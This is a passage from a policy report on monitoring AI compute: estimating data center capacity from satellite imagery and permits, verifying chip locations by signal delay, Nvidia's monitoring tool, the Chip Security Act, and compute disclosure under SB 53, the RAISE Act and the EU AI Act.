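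Permits provide details that satellite images lack. A US data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Generator capacity is a rough guide to how much power the site will use, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install less backup capacity than they would need at full load.

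Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment gives analysts a way to estimate a site's power. Epoch AI's method has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products, and multiply by the number of units.
3. Subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the IT power.
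4. Infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.
5. Multiply the number of chips by their speed to get H100-equivalents.

At a Google data center in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model's estimate of their capacity was 210.5 MW. A permit listed the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's IT power, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of these cases, so the comparisons overstate its accuracy on new sites. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the true value is probably between 71 and 140 MW.

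Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated a power use of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Its analysts caught the error because no building of that size could use so much power.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about a site's power use or the number and type of its chips. The Omaha result is good evidence against their claim about power. Their doubts about chips are harder to dismiss, because Epoch AI never sees the chips and usually infers their type from sales data.

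### A gigawatt site in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, covers more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Oracle owns the chips. At the end of May 2024, builders were starting to clear land for the first two buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Building 1 was fully running sixteen months later, around September 26, 2025. An image from that day shows cars parked in neat rows outside Building 1 and construction vehicles still around Building 2.

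Epoch AI's six estimates of the power each building needs, including cooling, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is IT power. That is enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, or 127,000 H100-equivalents. Together, the eight buildings need about 1.18 GW, including 824 MW of IT power, and hold about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, the site could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in just under three days.

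The usual uncertainty factor of 1.4 would put the site between 590 and 1,150 MW of IT power, or between 730,000 and 1.43 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty is smaller here because Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW per building. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI assumes they started around November 1, because Building 8 looked the same in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. If those two buildings are not running yet, the site has 764,000 H100-equivalents.

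Opening dates are hard to judge from the outside. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished on March 24, 2026, but Oracle implied in a statement a month later that only the first two buildings were in use. Epoch AI therefore put the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 in late May.

Images are more useful for early warning. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, went up faster than Abilene because the company started with an existing building. Even so, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows almost eight months between the first land clearing and the first working cluster. An overseer watching these two sites would have had eight to sixteen months' notice of new capacity. The quarterly notices that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered only the next six months.

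Images can also expose mistakes in official information. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with images of an earlier SpaceX site in Memphis and a data center in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, counted 59 turbines in mid-May 2026 images of the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The state regulator had confirmed 46, and the groups suing over the plant in April had believed there were 33. Some turbines may have arrived between the counts.

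### China's Horinger site and Colossus 2

Analysts rely more on images in China, where they have fewer permits and company filings to work with. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so they concluded it probably does not house powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four finished buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

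Three of the four appeared to be running. Analysts saw water vapor above a cooling tower at one building. They also saw colored "ghosts" around some of the fans, which showed that the blades were moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW of IT power is in use, after adjusting for a report that only about 76% of the server racks in the area are occupied.

Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each about 76% as fast as an H100, and 8,000 older ones. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

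That is roughly 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August. That estimate is fairly reliable. SpaceX's IPO filing implied about 946 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

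Horinger is far behind even at the top of its confidence interval, but this comparison of two sites is much weaker evidence about China's total compute. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. An older Epoch AI table listed a third, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents from January 2026. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that estimates of China's total data center capacity, for AI and all other uses, differ by a factor of 15. They track more than 1,000 facilities in China with a combined capacity of over 24 GW.

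### How small a data center analysts can find

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. The last column of the table shows how long a 10^26 FLOP run would take at 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | More than 9 months |
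| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | About 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | About 80 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment is too common to identify the site.

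Any site that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run within a few months needs well over 10 MW. Small sites matter more for other work, such as training biological models. A container with 100 H100s could reach the 2023 order's threshold for those models, 10^23 FLOP, in 29 days. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with sites that analysts cannot recognize.

The 10 MW limit depends heavily on one experiment. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, software that judges from a satellite image whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its test. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

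Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. Software that found half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were only ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The false alarm rate matters just as much in a wide search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If the software checked a million other buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, roughly as many as there are data centers of that size.

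Some large data centers have little visible cooling. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Analysts can still look for generators and a substation, but they can't use the cooling model. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide, and concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site at the top of that range would be big enough for frontier training. Satellite searches therefore make secret frontier training harder and riskier, but a government could not rely on them alone to verify that a rival was keeping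 an agreement.

### Electricity records and the power to cut supply

Utilities could use billing records to list customers that use a lot of power around the clock, since a data center's demand is fairly flat while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The list would also include smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Satellite images could rule out many of the smelters and factories, and the billing records could help find data centers that look like ordinary buildings in the images.

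This method needs the utility's cooperation, which a foreign rival is unlikely to allow. It also misses power that a company generates for itself. Colossus 2, for example, gets electricity from its own gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured pollution from that plant with a NASA satellite instrument that covers the mainland United States every hour. Such readings can show that a large plant is burning fuel, but not how the data center uses the electricity.

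Governments can also question data center operators directly, as the Energy Information Administration tried to do with cryptocurrency miners in 2024. The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year, with an exemption for defense sites. The 1,000-H100 site that looks like a hotel from above uses about twice that much power. The reports cover energy efficiency, not chips or training runs, but they could give a regulator a list of sites whose operators it could question. An owner who wanted to hide a site could still break the law and not report it.

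Texas, where Epoch AI tracks more sites than in any other state, has gone further with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that covers new customers needing 75 MW or more. They must tell the utility about their backup generators and about similar applications they have made elsewhere in the state. Those that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

This power could stop a data center, but the law gives it to the grid operator to prevent blackouts, so officials who wanted to halt a training run would need separate authority. A data center with enough backup generators could also keep computing after losing its grid supply, and Texas sometimes lets customers switch to their own generators instead of reducing their use.

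Pollution law can threaten a site that generates its own power. In May 2026, the civil rights group NAACP asked a court for an emergency order to shut down the turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that its operator was running them without permits. According to Cleanview, the operator responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. A court could have stopped one of the world's largest AI sites without considering what was being trained there. The same approach would not work against a developer with valid permits.

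### A cap in gigawatts

Neither images nor electricity bills show what the chips are computing. A site with a million H100-equivalents might be training one model, running thousands of experiments or answering customers' questions. SpaceX's own AI lab, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. According to Epoch AI, average power use is typically 60–80% of a site's capacity, so capacity is an upper limit on the work being done. To learn more, a regulator needs the cloud companies' records, a meter on the power supply or inspectors inside the building.

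*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates satellite monitoring as feasible within a year but unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Cottier and Bye's Horinger study gives some reason for more optimism about large modern sites, because AI servers need far more cooling per building, but they had no way to confirm their conclusion from inside.

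In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. He argues that self-improving AI will depend on huge additions of computing capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly. He compares gigawatt data centers to the nuclear facilities that countries declare to international inspectors, and thinks the data centers would be easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. His plan also includes inspecting sites and tracking chips.

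Wenger is right that new gigawatt sites are easy to find. The two countries could start checking each other's large construction projects with satellites they already have. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a limit would also interrupt very fast growth. If a shortage of compute for experiments holds back automated research, as some forecasters expect, slower construction could usefully delay it.

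But power is an imprecise measure of compute. Horinger uses about 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2 had in August but has only 7% as much compute, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. One gigawatt would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency and 480,000 at Horinger's. China could reasonably object that equal limits in gigawatts would give the United States about two and a half times as much new compute. The United States might worry that China would switch to more efficient chips. If Huawei's chips became as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger could go from 81,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents without using more power.

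The two sides would also have to agree on how much measurement error to accept. If estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, analysts could estimate a site at 1.3 GW when its owner had honestly declared 1 GW. Errors at different sites would partly cancel out in a national total, unless analysts had misjudged a type of cooling unit that one country used everywhere. Permits and stock market filings can narrow the range for American sites, but China would have to offer inspections or documents to make its total equally easy to check.

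Timing is a bigger problem. Wenger's limit applies to additional capacity, so it would not restrict existing data centers, including Abilene, which can already complete a 10^26 FLOP run every three days. If the limit also exempted sites under construction, it would have little effect at first. A project that began in January 2027 would open that September if it were built as fast as Colossus 2, and in May 2028 if it took as long as Abilene. To slow AI development in 2027, the two governments would have to halt construction that companies have already started and paid for.

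## Checking where chips are with existing software and firmware

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. A satellite image of a data center in Malaysia gives a rough idea of how many chips the building could hold, but it can't show whether the chips exported there last year are still inside. The quickest method to deploy relies on security features that Nvidia already builds into its chips, and needs only new software. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use such software. By then, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would cover far more exported chips.

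### The trade in smuggled chips

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes considerable evidence of AI chip diversion. The New York Times found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Financial Times traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by December 3, 2026, he was acknowledging to senators that smugglers get computers with Nvidia chips into China.

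Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The estimate is uncertain because the trade is hidden. If all the chips were H100s and one developer had them in one place, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks, but they were probably split among many buyers.

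Prosecutions have made smuggling more expensive without ending it. In May 2026, Taiwan brought its first criminal case over AI chips, against three people accused of using forged documents to send Nvidia servers to mainland China. The Next Web (2026) reported that the crackdown had pushed the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips to about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price. The higher price is good evidence that the controls restrict supply, but it also gives smugglers a markup of almost half a million dollars per server.

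### Measuring distance with a signal

Satellite navigation is of little use here, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. The main alternative is ping-based location verification, which works in four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the reply back.
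3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to reach the chip and return. A reply that arrives after 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km of the server, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

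| Round trip | The chip can be no farther away than |
|---|---|
| 0.32 milliseconds | 32 km (20 miles) |
| 0.8 milliseconds | 80 km (50 miles) |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km, roughly the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen |

The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip 40 km from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds to produce its signature. The server measures a total delay of 5.4 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 540 km. This doesn't locate the chip precisely, but it is enough to prove that the chip is not in Shenzhen.

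Cheating is hard because an evader can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A smuggler might use a computer in Malaysia to relay each challenge to a chip in China, but the detour would add to the delay. It would work better to extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia sign the replies. Since each chip has its own key, hiding 10,000 chips this way would mean extracting 10,000 keys, unless a flaw exposed them all at once. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Tech Times warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

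Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Transformer reports that it worked using ordinary servers on Google Cloud Run, but gives no measured accuracy. The available accuracy figures are estimates for the method in general. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50 miles, and Voltgrid News cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. Even 20 miles is too coarse to distinguish some data centers in Singapore from others across the strait in Malaysia. US export licenses name a destination, so an inspector might still have to determine which country a chip is in.

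The cost is small. IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is at most the price of 13 smuggled B300 servers in China. Renting servers from existing clouds, as in the demonstration, could cost even less. IAPS also thinks the work could take as little as six months. Critics of the Chip Security Act have pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. But James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replies that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, as the company's own documents show.

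### What Nvidia's software can prove

Nvidia had built a version of this by December 2025 and was demonstrating it privately. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reports that the feature estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. That could be enough to identify the country. The feature is part of a wider monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first presented the tool as an optional service that customers would install themselves to keep their chips running well.

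The table covers the several kinds of evidence the tool combines, plus one feature, firmware licensing, which is so far only a proposal. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell is its successor, and Vera Rubin is newer still.

| Feature | What it can show | Which Nvidia chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered | Blackwell and Vera Rubin, in Fleet Intelligence | Reveals neither place nor use |
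| Usage telemetry | How hard the chip is working, its temperature and its power use | Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin | The owner controls the computer that sends the data |
| Delay measurement | The farthest the chip can be from a server | Blackwell first; researchers have demonstrated it on the H100 | The chip has to be online |
| Firmware licensing | The chip has permission to run, and stops without it | Proposed for chips like the H100 | The owner has to install it first |

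Attestation means a chip proves facts about itself with a signature. In Nvidia's technical description, a program on the server requests measurements of the chip's state, and the chip signs them with certificates stored on the device. A remote Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or fail. The service runs the check every day, or whenever the customer requests it. This makes the location check more trustworthy, because a reply is unreliable if someone has altered the firmware that sends it.

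Telemetry, the stream of readings on power, memory and network links, is weaker evidence than the integrity check. Nvidia describes signatures for the check but not for the readings. The program that collects the readings is open source and runs on the customer's own machine, so a dishonest operator could rewrite it.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation but doesn't offer attestation for them, even though the demonstrations on H100s show that these chips can sign a reply. An Nvidia official told Reuters in 2025 that the company was looking at options for earlier generations. Extending attestation to Hopper chips would be useful because they made up much of the supply in 2024, the year of the 140,000-chip estimate.

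### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

A smuggler has no reason to install software that reports where a chip is. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Similarly, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join the monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

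Nvidia can require buyers to run this software sooner than any agency could write a rule, because they want its next generation of chips. Some buyers will welcome the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new federal rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing sales to honest customers, but said his company would adopt the software if that helped those customers get approval.

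The tool so far covers only a small share of the world's AI compute. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 chips. If they were all Blackwell chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would equal 250,000 H100s, or just over 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The requirement will raise that share, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

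A rule for neoclouds could also miss some kinds of smuggling, because the shell companies and distributors in Grunewald's account don't need to rent out chips. Nvidia would catch more diversion if it required every foreign buyer to enroll its chips and then compared the enrolled chips with its sales records. If a buyer of 10,000 chips had enrolled only 8,000 after three months, somebody could ask about the other 2,000.

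### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in the House. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42–0 in March 2026.

The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but leaves the choice of mechanism open. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) listed these options:

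- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certification by a company with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that it still securely controls all the chips;
- ping-based verification with a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the commerce secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence.

The department could therefore satisfy the law without any pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the committee's text with those in the original bill. The last column of the table below assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines.

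| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of possible diversion | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if the secretary chooses | Up to 2 years after the assessment | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

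Rehman argues that the first deadline could be too late if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect. But the department could act before the deadlines, and it has good reason to, because the committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

The committee did make one important improvement to the reporting requirement. Under the July 2025 draft, a company with an export license had to report to BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip had moved, gone to another user or been tampered with. The March 2026 text calls for a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. This is much more useful because a smuggled chip is likely to stop responding, leaving the company without proof that it was moved.

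By December 2026, the bill was part of the negotiations over the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China had objected to the plan to include it and two other export-control measures. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

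The negotiators' final text was due within days, so the deadlines could still change. According to Faisal's summary, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice between the two.

### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said the opposite. He recalled its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes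 the interview.

Foster sponsors the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia has since said it will require customers to use a location-verification tool, which suggests that such a tool is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop".

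The association's "untested" objection is stronger. Nobody has published results from millions of chips on ordinary networks, with some owners trying to cheat. Trade groups wanted proof at global scale before any mandate, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because only deployment can supply the proof. The expansion of Fleet Intelligence could provide evidence before a mandate. Nvidia or BIS could publish how often chips with honest owners fail the check, so that regulators would know how many false alarms to expect from a wider requirement.

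### Old chips, offline chips and inspections

The Chip Security Act would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already in a foreign data center would apparently not be covered until someone moved them through legal channels, and chips already in China illegally would never be covered. If the requirement took effect in December 2027 and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, half of the stock in December 2028 would predate the requirement. Chips that stay in the United States would never need a mechanism.

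Even a chip with the right software can avoid the check by staying offline, since it doesn't need the internet to train a model. Some honest owners, such as banks, also run "air-gapped" data centers, which have no outside connection for security reasons. A missing reply could therefore mean that the chip was stolen, is broken or is in an air-gapped data center. Location verification can identify chips that need follow-up, but it can't locate those that don't reply.

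Inspectors then have to visit the site, but they do not need to examine every chip, because a random sample of serial numbers quickly reveals large losses. If 10% of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the sample must be about 300 for a similar chance. Inspectors could also have each sampled chip sign a challenge on the spot, which would work without an internet connection and would expose a relabeled substitute.

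Sampling fails if the owner can bring the chips back for the day of the audit. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The criticism is fair, but the Commerce Department could fix this by choosing random dates. Staffing is a larger obstacle, as Transformer describes BIS as extremely short of resources. Inspectors abroad also need the host government's permission.

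The bill would let the department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported, and Rehman also wants to make this compulsory. Inspectors would need the record to draw a sample for the inspections above.

### Fear of backdoors

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to get in). Nvidia says they have no backdoors, hardware tracking or kill switches. The company worries that foreign customers who distrust American chips will buy Huawei's. Transformer notes that a mandate could therefore weaken the reliance on American technology that the administration wants to encourage.

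Supporters reply that a ping reveals an approximate location and nothing about the customer's data or models. The software can also be open for anyone to examine, unlike the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. This answer is convincing for the ping alone, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends power and usage readings to Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund itself notes that power patterns could reveal when a company is training. Foreign customers would more easily accept a separate program that only measured location.

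Supporters also overstate the bill's protections. The July 2025 draft does not ban kill switches or backdoors, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The draft says only that nothing in it should be read as *directing* the commerce secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or anything that undermines cybersecurity.

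### Licenses that could switch a chip off

A chip that failed a location check would keep working, and disabling it would require a feature much closer to what foreign customers fear. In 2024, Petrie proposed offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid license signed by a regulator. The firmware checks the signature and expiry date, and disables the chip if the license has expired. The owner can load a new license by hand, so the chip never has to go online. Petrie argued that a firmware update could add this to existing chips that can verify their firmware, block a return to an older version and store data securely, and that the H100 appeared to meet these requirements.

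This would solve the problem of silent chips, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its license expired. But it would work only on chips that had already received the update. Smugglers who already have chips would not install it, and someone with enough skill and equipment could attack the hardware directly. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licenses to anyone.

The length of the license also affects whether a regulator can interrupt a training run. If each license lasted 30 days, a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run without renewing any of them. Weekly licenses would let a regulator interrupt the run, but an honest owner would have to load 100,000 new licenses every week, and any delay at the regulator would shut down a data center. Another of Petrie's designs, which Ansari describes, would make each license run out after a set amount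 of computation instead of a set time, but it needs new circuits on the chip.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would go well beyond the Chip Security Act and would probably meet much stronger resistance.

A cooperative developer can stop its own work without these measures. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The control is in the software that manages the company's computers, so it is fast and already works, but OpenAI decides when to use it. A government with the legal power could order a company to keep such a system and act on official requests.

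### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

If a company in Shenzhen rents 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur, every chip can pass a location check, because the chips are genuine and are where the exporter said they would be. Renting becomes the obvious substitute as smuggling gets harder, so location verification is much more useful alongside the November rule on remote access than alone.

The value of location checks also depends on which sales the US government permits. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the approach makes sense only if the government wants to restrict China's access to chips. In December 2026, BIS was still considering licenses for H200 sales to China case by case, while another measure attached to the defense bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. A chip that BIS has licensed for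 Shanghai would pass its location check there, so the US government would need other evidence to learn what its owner is training, starting with what developers disclose.

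## What developers disclose about training compute

A developer knows how much compute it used to train its model, so the easiest way to find out is to ask. Some laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use compute only to decide which companies have duties, such as publishing a safety plan. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to report the figure, as did Biden's revoked executive order. A regulator can compare the reported figure with a cloud company's records or a satellite image.

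| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Voluntary publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Any time |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 | Whichever the company chooses |
| Companies with the most duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Any provider of a model above 10^25 | None |
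| Is the compute figure required? | No | No, though a state office can write further rules | Yes | No |
| Who sees it | Nobody | Nobody | EU and national regulators | Everyone |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### California and New York

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Its duties therefore apply before the run crosses the threshold, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has begun. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law.

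When a developer releases the model to others, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A company with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the role of outside evaluators. It must separately publish and follow a safety framework. None of these requirements includes disclosing the number of operations used to train the model.

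A developer could finish a run in January, use the model for its own research until July, and only then publish its first report on the model. SB 53 partly covers the months in between by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and concern risk rather than compute.

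The fines are small for companies of this size. Renting enough H100s for a 10^26 run costs about $139 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of that. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a well-funded startup with few sales could train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties, with no fine under this law for ignoring them.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these fines. The current one, Rob Bonta, has shown he is willing to sue a leading developer. According to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he filed a suit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

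New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As chips became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted larger training runs. If rental prices fell by 30%, a 10^26 run that now costs $139 million would cost $97 million, and its developer would no longer be covered.

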